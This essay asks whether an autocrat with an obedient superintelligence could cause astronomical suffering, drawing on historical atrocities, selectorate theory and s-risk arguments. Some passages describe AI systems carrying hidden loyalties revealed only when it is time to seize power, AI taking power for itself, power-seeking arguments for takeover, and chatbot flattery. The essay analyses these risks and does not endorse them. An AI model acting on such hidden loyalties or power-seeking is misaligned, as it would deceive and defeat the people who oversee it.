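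Past rulers' treatment of their enemies is better evidence, and it is somewhat reassuring. Stalin could have kept his defeated rivals alive and in pain for years. He usually had them tortured for confessions and more names and then shot, and he showed little interest in prolonging the torture once it had served that purpose. But he also had a practical reason to kill them, because a living rival might escape or find supporters. A ruler with perfectly secure prisons would not have that reason.

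### Malevolent leaders

Althaus and Tobias Baumann had earlier written about the personalities of such rulers in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They use "malevolent" for people who score high on narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had such traits, and that malevolent people are more likely than others to seek power and more ruthless in getting it. They suggest developing tests for malevolence that are hard to cheat, which could help keep such people out of powerful positions.

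A ruler can be malevolent without being a fanatic. Althaus and colleagues think that malevolent people are usually self-interested, so others may be able to buy them off. Fanatics will often make sacrifices to punish their enemies, and are more likely to still want this after careful thought. The leaders of fanatical movements are often both malevolent and fanatical. Hitler and Mao needed millions of believers to carry out their plans. A leader with obedient machines would not, so his own character would matter more and his followers' beliefs less.

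The evidence that malevolence causes atrocities comes mostly from biographies. A biographer who already knows that a man killed millions can easily find signs of sadism in his youth. Nobody has tested a large group of leaders before they took power and then tracked which of them committed atrocities. A critic quoted in Asia Society's *Frank Dikötter, Author of 'Mao's Great Famine'* objects that Dikötter's focus on a sadistic and vindictive Mao leaves out the split with the Soviet Union, the 1959 uprising in Tibet and how sincerely many Chinese people trusted him. Mao's character may explain why he punished Peng Dehuai for criticising him, but not why the other leaders at Lushan let him.

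## Theory: which constraints an obedient superintelligence would remove

Even the cruelest ruler needs the people around him to go along with him, as the other leaders at Lushan did with Mao. Selectorate theory explains what he has to give them in return for their support, and the "dictator's dilemma" explains why they so rarely tell him the truth. Scholars developed these ideas without AI in mind, but the ideas help predict which limits on past atrocities would remain if machines did the work of soldiers, clerks and police.

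### What a ruler pays his supporters

In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) call the people with a real say in who leads a country its selectorate. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Kim Jong Il's coalition, for example, was a few hundred to a few thousand generals and officials, whom he kept happy with cars and good jobs.

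A leader survives if he gives each member of his coalition at least as much as a rival would. The rival can promise them the whole treasury today, but once he is in power he will choose his own favourites. If the coalition has *W* members and the selectorate has *S*, each person who helped him has only a *W*/*S* chance of keeping their place.

We can see what this means for the ruler in a simplified version of the model, in which he pays his supporters only in money and each unit of money is worth the same to them. If a payment next year is worth *d* times the same payment now, he must hand over this share of his revenue:

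(1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* × *W*/*S*)

Suppose *d* is 0.9. A ruler whose coalition is 1% of the selectorate has to pay out about 10% of his revenue. If he needs half the selectorate, he pays 18%, and if he needs all of it, he pays everything. He can pay a small coalition less because its members know they are easy to replace.

If obedient machines did all the coalition's work, the coalition's size, *W*, would fall to zero, and a rival would have nobody to win over. In practice, the coalition would shrink to the people who could still change the machines' instructions.

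The theory also covers how governments treat people outside the coalition. Free speech, education and good roads make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but free speech also helps them organise a revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments facing revolutionary pressure usually expanded such freedoms if they depended on their citizens' work, but tended to cut them and become more authoritarian if they had income from oil or foreign aid. Income from AI would probably resemble oil income in this respect, because it would not depend on most people's work.

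Critics have challenged some of the theory's early statistical tests, and its authors accepted part of the criticism. The theory also assumes that leaders want power and money above all, so it can suggest how much a ruler could get away with, but not whether he would want to punish anyone.

### How fear hides the truth

Wintrobe (1998) argued in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that a dictator can't tell whether people admire him or only fear him. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen after Greek cities sent him all their prizes for lyre playing. Wintrobe argued that this uncertainty makes powerful dictators insecure, because the people who want them gone are afraid to say so.

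Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, tested this argument with a mathematical model. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 40% chance that his people support him, and a crowd then cheers him. In a mildly repressive country, an unpopular ruler might get cheers only 10% of the time, so the cheering raises his estimate to 87%. In a very repressive country, an unpopular ruler might get cheers 90% of the time, so the cheering raises his estimate only to 43%.

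He then has to decide whether to send out his security forces against a threat that may not exist. In the model, a very repressive ruler does so, because his forces are already on the payroll and cost little to use. He may therefore be quite safe, contrary to what Wintrobe thought, but he also cracks down on people who were no danger to him. A moderately repressive ruler is more likely to believe the public's show of support and lose power. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, who was visibly shocked in 1989 when a crowd that party officials had assembled for him began to jeer.

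An AI that could find out what people really thought would end this dilemma for the ruler. He would have less reason for needless crackdowns, and his opponents would be less likely to surprise him.

### A workforce loyal to one person

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person seize a country and run it without anyone's support. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They describe three ways in which such systems could make a coup easier:

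- A head of state or general could order AI systems that openly put his commands first.
- Someone who builds the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which they would hide until it was time to act.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outwit or hack everyone else.

After the coup, the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* contrasts this with a military regime in Ghana that gave up power because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it governed. The regime needed their cooperation to run the country, but with sufficiently powerful AI it could have replaced anyone who refused.

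Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect AI systems to obey one person by default. In a democracy, courts, legislators and journalists would press for systems that put the law first. But the law may be unclear, and an army at war could deploy robots in a hurry. In one of their scenarios, the army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't specify what they should do when the two conflict. An established autocrat would have an easier time, since he could tell the developers whom the machines must obey.

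This argument rests on scenarios, because nobody has yet had such a workforce. The most doubtful step may be the transition from human troops to robots. Generals who saw that robots were about to replace them would have a strong reason to move against the ruler while they still commanded troops. But like most coup plotters, they would not know who else would join them, and the ruler could automate one unit at a time.

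### Labour, true reports and leaks

Robots would end a state's need for prison labour if they could log, mine and build more cheaply than prisoners. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. The Gulag's need for workers gave prisoners little protection, so losing that protection might not change much for them.

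An obedient superintelligence could also remove the state's need for its people's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments serve their people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn them into democracies after about two generations. A government that got its income and its army from machines would have less reason to make such investments.

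True reports, by contrast, would become easier to get. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt this in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, because officials in a dictatorship distort the data that computers receive. Officials hide incidents when leaders demand stability and invent threats when leaders demand vigilance, and the computer makes the false figures look reliable. This is a good objection to any system that depends on officials for its data, but a superintelligence with its own satellites and drones could measure grain supplies itself. This would inform the ruler only if the superintelligence reported honestly and the ruler listened.

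Leaks would become rarer, because most have come from clerks, guards and other insiders, whom a superintelligence could replace. Machines are already replacing some of them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance. But Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that sufficiently powerful AI could break into almost any computer system. A foreign government with AI as good as the ruler's might therefore steal his files without an insider's help. It might not publish what it found, though, because a spy agency lacks a witness's reasons for doing so.

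### Refusal, defection and foreign armies

Amodei argues that current autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane many people are willing to be. Machines trained to obey would have no such limits. He seems right about machines but too optimistic about people, as the policemen at Józefów showed. Refusal has mattered most when soldiers faced large crowds of their own compatriots, as in Romania in 1989.

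Rulers can also hire people who feel less sympathy for the victims. In January 2026 millions of Iranians protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that it may have killed more than 30,000 people. Obedient machines would give every ruler a force like this without the need to recruit abroad.

Disloyal elites would also be much less dangerous to a ruler, because officers with no troops can't stage a coup. But he would have to trust whoever trained and repaired his machines. An engineer could overthrow a dictator by making the machines secretly loyal to himself, just as a company director could use secret loyalties to seize power. Davidson thinks 10% of an army's robots might be enough to seize power if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A ruler who couldn't check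 the machines himself would need other experts or AI systems to check them, and he would have to trust those too.

Foreign armies could constrain a ruler more or less than they do now, depending on who has the better AI. A ruler with a large lead might have nothing to fear from them, but one who fell far behind could be easier to overthrow than past dictators were, even if he had nuclear weapons. Amodei worries that powerful AI could find nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. These abilities would be frightening in a tyrant's hands, but they could also let another country invade a nuclear-armed state that was murdering its people, which no country has done. The invading country would still need a reason of its own to act.

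### Succession and the decision to stop

Rulers have long tried to avoid death. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il Sung spent public money on longevity research and received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. A superintelligence might prolong a ruler's life more effectively, or it might keep enforcing his orders after he died. Either would remove the opportunity for reform that Stalin's death gave his successors.

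But the ruler might prefer to leave the machines to his son or a favourite. The new ruler could then empty the camps in a day, or keep them open, without having to persuade the police, the army or the party. Succession would still give prisoners some hope, but that hope would depend entirely on the new ruler's character.

The ruler could also call off a purge himself, as Stalin did in 1938, and obedient machines would stop at once. But he would have fewer practical reasons to do so, because many of the problems that may have influenced Stalin would be gone. Machines could process any number of cases and build new prisons quickly, and the economy would not suffer when the police shot engineers.

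Forethought points out that anyone who decides to take over is likely to be less moral than average, which makes it riskier to rely on an autocrat's conscience. This applies less to someone who inherited power.

The table assumes that the AI really does what the ruler wants:

| Constraint | Likely effect of AI | How | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for labour | Removed | Machines replace prisoners and most other workers | Robots do physical work more cheaply than people |
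| True reports to the ruler | Strengthened | AI collects its own data, without frightened officials | The AI is honest, and the ruler listens to bad news |
| Leaks | Weakened | Fewer clerks and guards know the secrets | The ruler can protect his files from foreign AI |
| Refusal by subordinates | Removed | Machines carry out orders that people might refuse | Robots can replace soldiers, and developers train them to obey |
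| Elite defection | Weakened | Officials command nobody | The ruler can trust the people who maintain the machines |
| Foreign defeat | Removed, kept or strengthened | Better AI wins wars | The effect depends on whether the ruler leads, matches or trails his rivals |
| Death and succession | Weakened or removed | AI prolongs the ruler's life or enforces his orders after it | He finds a way to live much longer, or gives no successor the power to change his orders |
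| The ruler's decision to stop | Kept, with weaker reasons | Machines stop on command but cause fewer practical problems | The ruler is alive and still controls them |

Refusal to carry out orders and the state's need for labour did little to protect people in the worst cases, so losing these constraints may matter less than it first seems. Losing the chance for reform when a leader is replaced would be much more serious, because Stalin's successors emptied most of his camps.

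### Could it lead to less suffering?

A ruler with enough robots wouldn't have to work prisoners to death in mines or logging camps. He might still arrest just as many people, since Stalin imprisoned most of his victims for reasons other than their labor.

When a state no longer gains from exploiting people, it may also have less reason to protect them. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays by Drago and Laine, argues that governments and companies that get their income from AI will stop investing in people, because educating or paying them will bring no return. Many countries with large oil revenues already treat ordinary people worse than countries that depend on a wider range of work.

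The comparison with oil is less alarming on mass killing. Oil-rich Gulf monarchies fund generous services for their citizens, and neglecting people is different from wanting to hurt them. If AI made a country extremely rich, the government could feed everyone with a tiny part of its income. But Gulf rulers also have reasons to keep their citizens content. A ruler who could not lose power would not need to buy anyone's loyalty, so people's lives would depend on how much he cared about them.

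There is a stronger argument that AI would prevent famines like Mao's. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* uses a mathematical model to explain why dictators make disastrous decisions, and gives the Great Leap Forward as an example. A dictator who represses people has more to lose if he falls, so he chooses officials more for loyalty than competence, and they let him make worse mistakes. Sonin (2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, also discusses why rulers give loyalists jobs that require competence.

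An obedient superintelligence would be both loyal and competent, so a ruler wouldn't have to choose between the two. It could have told Mao in 1958 that taking peasants off the land to smelt iron would leave crops unharvested. But real officials sometimes did more than warn, for example by hiding grain or understating the harvest. An obedient superintelligence could not have done that, and if Mao had ignored its warning, his machines would have collected all the grain.

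Easier control might also make terror unnecessary. Gehlbach and colleagues discuss work by the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who distinguish "spin dictatorships" from "fear dictatorships". A spin dictator stays in power mainly by making people think he governs well. If AI made propaganda much more persuasive, he would have less reason to jail or kill anyone.

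In a model by Gehlbach and colleagues, rigged elections and similar manipulation can lead a ruler to choose more repression when building a police force is moderately hard. Manipulation replaces repression when he has more freedom to choose how repressive to be. A ruler with superintelligent AI would probably have that freedom, so the model gives some support to the hopeful view. But the model's ruler only wants to stay in power, and many of the worst rulers wanted more than that.

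It is also uncertain how well manipulation would work. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Truex interviewed Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, who study Chinese censorship. Pan doubts that AI will persuade people as much in real elections, where many candidates compete for attention, as it does in experiments. A dictator would not face that competition, and both scholars worry about everyone getting information from a few models that one government can control.

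Roberts also describes work by Eddie Yang on a weakness of present systems. If people are afraid to criticise the government, a censor's AI sees few examples of criticism and learns to recognise it poorly, so it may miss what people write when a crisis comes and they start to speak openly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes the same argument and adds that people invent puns and code words faster than the software can learn them. These are real problems for systems that learn from labelled examples, but they seem much less serious for a superintelligence that understands criticism and can work out what new puns and code words mean.

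Anastasopoulos and Lian think some errors will remain however good AI becomes. Suppose ten people in a population of a million are real threats, and a system for detecting them is 99% accurate. It will find nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so the police must either ignore its warnings or arrest many people by mistake. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that more computing power can't change this.

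That is true only if accuracy stays at 99%. A second, equally accurate and independent check would cut the false alarms to about 100, and a third to about one. Real checks are seldom fully independent, and no system can predict with certainty who will rebel next year. But these errors would limit harm only if the ruler cared about them, and Stalin and the authorities in Xinjiang accepted enormous numbers of mistakes.

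### If the AI is less obedient than the ruler thinks

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. A dictator's engineers could make this problem worse by changing the system whenever it annoyed him. They would be training it to please him, much as Mao's promotions rewarded officials who promised huge harvests.

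A flattering AI might tell an autocrat that a famine was a rumour or that everyone he suspected was guilty. It could be more dangerous than a flattering official, whom an honest colleague might contradict, because every copy of the AI might give the same answer. He could guard against this by comparing several independently trained systems and rewarding accurate predictions, but only if he wanted to know when he was wrong.

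*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because autonomous AI will develop in ways that governments cannot predict or punish and people who lose their jobs will become angry. If this is right, the ruler may lose control altogether. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a similar danger, in which AI systems help someone seize power and later take it for themselves. That would end that person's power to cause suffering, but the AI might not treat people any better.

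Even an obedient AI may have more than one controller. Forethought recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that important orders need approval from several officials. These controllers would then form a new winning coalition. If each could veto an order to kill civilians, one decent person among them might stop it. The arrangement would fail if one controller could get rid of the others, as Stalin did after starting as one member of a collective leadership.

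Rival states with equally good AI could prevent any one ruler from conquering the world. Amodei warns, however, that such a balance might leave several autocracies that could not defeat one another but could each repress their own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves. Free countries could still take in refugees, publish stolen files and show people elsewhere that life could be better. Caplan thought foreign countries had helped to soften totalitarian regimes in this way, which doesn't require an invasion.

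## From past death tolls to astronomical suffering: how far the inference reaches

The suffering a regime causes depends on how many people it hurts, how badly and for how long:

total suffering = people affected × severity × duration

Here "people affected" means the average number suffering at any one time. The Gulag held about 1.5 million prisoners at a time for 24 years, which gives the total of roughly 35 million person-years. Weighting by severity would then count a year in a logging camp where prisoners were starving more heavily than a milder year, but there is no agreed scale for severity.

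Historians know most about how long the suffering lasted, because they can usually date the start and end of a regime or a wave of killing. They can also estimate how many people were affected, but only for states that ruled part of one planet. They know least about how severe the suffering was.

Large changes in the first and last factors alone would produce far more suffering than any past atrocity. Suppose one ruler controlled the whole world and kept 1% of its 8 billion people in camps for a thousand years, treating them no worse than Stalin treated his prisoners. The Gulag held a slightly larger share of the Soviet population in 1950. The camps would account for 80 billion person-years of imprisonment, more than 2,000 times the Gulag's total. The resulting suffering might still be less than all the suffering that people and animals have ever experienced, so it isn't clear that it would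 count as an s-risk.

### How long could a regime last?

A hazard rate is the chance that something which has lasted until now ends in the next year. Suppose a cruel regime has a 5% chance each year of ending through the ruler's death or fall, 3% through an elite revolt, 2% through foreign defeat and 2% through economic failure. These numbers are invented, and only illustrate how the arithmetic works. If the rates are constant and independent, we can add them up and divide 1 by the total to get the expected duration:

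| What can still end the regime | Yearly rate | Expected duration | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 12% | About 8 years | 1 in 160,000 |
| Revolt, foreign defeat or economic failure | 7% | 14 years | 1 in 1,100 |
| Foreign defeat or economic failure | 4% | 25 years | 1 in 55 |
| Foreign defeat only | 2% | 50 years | 1 in 7 |
| Foreign defeat, but much less likely | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 9 in 10 |

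Each constraint matters more when fewer others are left. Removing a 2% annual risk adds less than two years to the expected life of a regime that faces a total annual risk of 12%, but 25 years to that of a regime that faces 4%. Foreign armies have rarely stopped mass killing, but they could become the most important constraint if AI removed the others.

Real hazard rates change over time and depend on one another. A ruler becomes more likely to die as he ages, and a new regime may be easier to overthrow than one that has had time to purge its rivals. A lost war can also ruin the economy and turn the generals against the ruler, so removing one danger may reduce several others. But if every guard, soldier and censor were a copy of the same AI system, one flaw could bring down the whole regime at once.

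We also don't know the rates, and this uncertainty makes the expected duration longer. If the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1% a year, the expected duration is 525 years, the average of 50 and 1,000 years. Using the average rate of 1.05% would give only 95 years. Most of the expected suffering therefore comes from the possibility that the regime is extremely stable, even if that isn't the most likely possibility.

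History can't show that any regime is that stable. North Korea has lasted 78 years, but a regime with a yearly collapse rate of almost 4% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of surviving that long. To be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.1%, we would need about 3,000 years of observations without a collapse. 80,000 Hours notes that no oppressive regime has entrenched itself in unchanging form for more than a century or so.

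A regime can also stay in power after its worst cruelty ends, as Stalin's did after the Great Terror. The table would overstate the suffering if the ruler lost interest in hurting people while still in power.

### Could AI keep a regime's goals fixed?

The worst outcomes would require a regime's goals to survive along with the regime, because a regime might survive for a thousand years and still become much kinder. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky discusses "lock-in", the idea that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He calls it a weak point in his argument about the importance of this century, partly because he had no in-depth technical report to support it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

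In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed descriptions of almost any set of values far into the future without errors. They argue it would also be technically possible to build institutions out of AI systems that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

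The first part is easier to believe, because computers can already correct copying errors. Suppose each digit in a single copy of a ruler's instructions has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year. If he keeps three copies and a machine restores each digit by majority vote, the chance falls to about 0.03%. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001%. Human institutions have nothing this reliable. The Soviet Communist Party kept Lenin's collected works intact and still changed its policies completely.

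Preserving the words of an order is much easier than preserving its meaning. If Stalin had ordered his machines to punish kulaks forever, they would eventually have had to decide who counted as a kulak in a country with no peasants. The argument therefore depends on AGI and not just good storage, because an AI that understood Stalin well enough could judge new cases as he would have.

Finnveden and his co-authors describe what would be possible, not what is likely. Someone would have to solve intent alignment first, since an AI that misunderstood a ruler's goals at the start would not serve them, however long it obeyed. The institution would also have to defend itself against rivals. A living ruler might not want to fix his goals, because he could then never change his mind. The same technology could protect good values, such as a permanent ban on torture, so lock-in makes it more important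 who is in charge when it happens.

### More victims and worse suffering

If people settle other planets, the number of possible victims could become enormous. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If one star in a million had a settlement of a billion people, the total population would be 100 trillion, about 12,000 times today's. A ruler who imprisoned 1% of those people would have a trillion prisoners.

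An autocrat would not need to rule everyone to cause astronomical suffering. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics who controlled only 1% of the reachable universe could still do so. It cites forecasters on the website Metaculus, who put the chance that several powers will share transformative AI at 74%. In such a world, a cruel regime might keep its share indefinitely, because weapons or distance could deter others from attacking it. 80,000 Hours thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the far future through control of one great power, which could then influence how people govern space.

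Digital minds could increase all three factors. If software can feel, a ruler could copy it as easily as any other file. A thousand copies running a hundred times faster than a human brain would together go through 100,000 years of experience in one year. A person in terrible pain eventually faints, goes numb or dies, but a programmer could build a digital mind without those limits.

The ruler might cause the suffering without wanting it, and the nearest comparison is factory farming. Althaus and colleagues suggest that a regime could exploit digital minds for profit, and that other countries might not intervene if they doubted that software could feel anything.

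No past case bears directly on space settlement or digital minds, and nobody knows whether software can suffer. If it can't, a large part of the worry about astronomical suffering disappears. The history of the Gulag can support the claim that some rulers would lock up 1% of their subjects, but we can't use it to estimate how many subjects a future ruler will have.

### Objections to arguing from the past

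The worst cases are few and closely related. Mao copied collective farms and five-year plans from Stalin, and Soviet occupiers helped Kim Il Sung take power. These regimes are better understood as branches of one political movement than as three independent tests of what dictators do, so it is impossible to calculate a reliable probability from them. But one good example is enough to warn of what is possible, and the same movement produced regimes that lasted for decades under very different conditions.

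We also choose which dictators to study based on what we already know they did. Svolik's list of fallen dictators has over 300 names, while Conley and Hazlett's list of the worst mass killings has only 43 entries, and dictators were not responsible for all of them. Most dictators are corrupt and repressive but don't kill on anything like Mao's scale. So a randomly chosen autocrat with an obedient superintelligence would probably not be another Stalin.

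That is a strong objection to the claim that such an AI would lead to astronomical suffering under most autocrats. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the risk deserves attention, because a few atrocities account for most of the deaths in the historical record. The person who ended up with the AI would also not be chosen at random, especially if he had used it to seize power.

Death tolls are also a poor measure of torment. Killing a prisoner ends his suffering, so a large death toll can't show that a ruler would have wanted to keep people alive in agony. Althaus and colleagues accept that death counts miss much of the harm, and used them mainly because deaths are easier to measure. They point to North Korea, where the regime has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, but nearly half of the country's 26 million people are malnourished and the whole population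 lives under threat of punishment.

Past state atrocities caused a great deal of suffering, but they don't show that rulers want endless torture, which the very worst scenarios require. The camps and torture chambers of Hitler, Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge provide some evidence of such a desire. Althaus and colleagues argue that the suffering there often went beyond what was needed to frighten people or extract information, so the wish to punish was probably part of the motive. But none of these regimes kept large numbers of people alive just to hurt them.

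The most encouraging objection is that most autocracies have given up mass killing. About half the world's countries are autocracies, according to figures that 80,000 Hours cites, but Althaus and colleagues count only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its output. China's leaders replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic government decades ago. Fanatics also tend to make bad decisions because they reject evidence, so the longer AGI takes, the weaker they may be when it arrives.

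How reassuring this is depends on why the killing declined. If rulers came to care more about their people, obedient machines would not change that. If they killed less because mass killing damaged the economy or brought foreign pressure, machines could remove those reasons. Some may have found that prisons and surveillance work better, as in Xinjiang, in which case deaths could fall while years of confinement rise. The killings in Iran in January 2026 show that an autocracy can still turn to mass violence quickly when its rulers feel threatened.

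### Is a cruel ruler worse than a misaligned AI?

Althaus and colleagues conclude that the worst futures may come from fanatics who misuse an AI that obeys them, rather than from misaligned AI. They point out that fanatics and malevolent people often value others' suffering for its own sake, and an obedient AI would let them cause it.

Forethought's Tom Davidson expects an AI to be less sadistic and vengeful than a person, and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. But Davidson compares only the AI systems and people that would seize power. The training of such an AI would have failed in at least one important way, so its other values might be bad too, while a human who seized power would be more likely than most to be callous or vindictive. Like Hadshar, though, Davidson thinks that a ruler who was already secure might become less cruel.

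The ruler is the worse danger only if developers solve alignment well enough for him to control a superintelligence, and if he is cruel and stays cruel once he is safe. Some researchers hope an AI could reduce this danger by doing what its controller would want if he knew more and had thought harder. Althaus and colleagues doubt this would work with a fanatic, who may want to be more devout rather than better informed.

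The argument also requires misaligned AI to cause less suffering than the autocrat would, which is far from certain. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2014) leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering. Tomasik expected a rogue AI to colonise the galaxy without necessarily caring about the pain of weaker creatures. It might run billions of digital workers or detailed simulations, and if these could feel, it could cause astronomical suffering without any malice. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) likewise treats s-risks as a problem of superintelligence in general, not only of cruel rulers.

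Others think loss of control is the more likely danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, say there are reasonable arguments that AI takeover is the default outcome unless people make a serious effort to prevent it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set out the reasoning. More power and resources could help an AI achieve almost any goal. If its goal differs from ours and it can defeat us, it has a reason to take control so that nobody can interfere.

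This side also rests on the assumptions that the AI would pursue goals consistently enough to plan for them, and that the benefits of seizing power would outweigh the drawbacks. One objection is that modest power would be enough for many goals, and that a direct approach might work better than world domination. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior AI would need little effort to dominate the world, and could pursue its goal directly at the same time. Another objection is that training may produce a bundle of habits instead of one overriding goal. They answer that an AI able to do any intellectual work would still have to plan, and so would notice that power is useful. They present this argument as credible but not proven.

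If loss of control is more likely than a cruel ruler getting an obedient superintelligence, the ruler would have to cause proportionally more suffering for the two risks to matter equally. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a misaligned takeover and a 1% chance of such a ruler. The ruler would then have to cause ten times as much suffering as the takeover. That is quite possible if the misaligned AI killed everyone, because the suffering would be over quickly, but much less likely if it filled the galaxy with suffering software.

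Some of the disagreement is about values. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that losing control of AI could endanger humanity's survival. Someone who cares most about survival would see extinction as about the worst possible outcome, but someone who cares most about preventing extreme suffering would consider an endless dictatorship full of torture chambers worse. A LessWrong commenter on Forethought's essay argued that even under a terrible ruler, things might improve one day, whereas extinction is final. This is a good argument against preferring extinction to an ordinary dictatorship, but it relies on the possibility of improvement, which lock-in would remove.

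Other replies to the essay argued that whether human or AI rulers are the bigger danger depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, future AI systems may be as decent as Davidson expects, which would make human rulers the bigger worry. If it is hard, training AI by rewarding results could give it strange goals no human would share, and a human ruler would probably be safer. Another reader doubted that a human ruler would be safe even then, since Hitler needed other people's cooperation and might have killed nearly everyone if he could have replaced them with machines.

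The two dangers are also linked, because a ruler can't reliably use an AI that doesn't obey him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma in which better alignment reduces the risk of AI takeover but can increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current techniques probably do increase it, but they see no reason in principle why alignment always must. They recommend better governance along with technical methods for keeping AI under control. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps public arguments about AI risk, finds a similar split. Eight of its speakers argued that the danger is human misuse, not AI acting on its own. Seven warned that concentrated control of AI could lead to oppression that might be permanent, a view that is compatible with also fearing AI acting on its own.

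Fear of a cruel ruler can also make loss of control more likely. If people in a democracy think a foreign autocrat might get superintelligence first, they have a reason to race him to it. Rendall and colleagues accept that being overtaken by a rival is a real danger, but argue that racing encourages everyone to neglect safety and that the winner might then lose control of what it built. They don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to put safety and cooperation first. Their advice is most convincing if China would respond to restraint. If a determined dictator were already close to success, slowing down could leave him with the only superintelligence.
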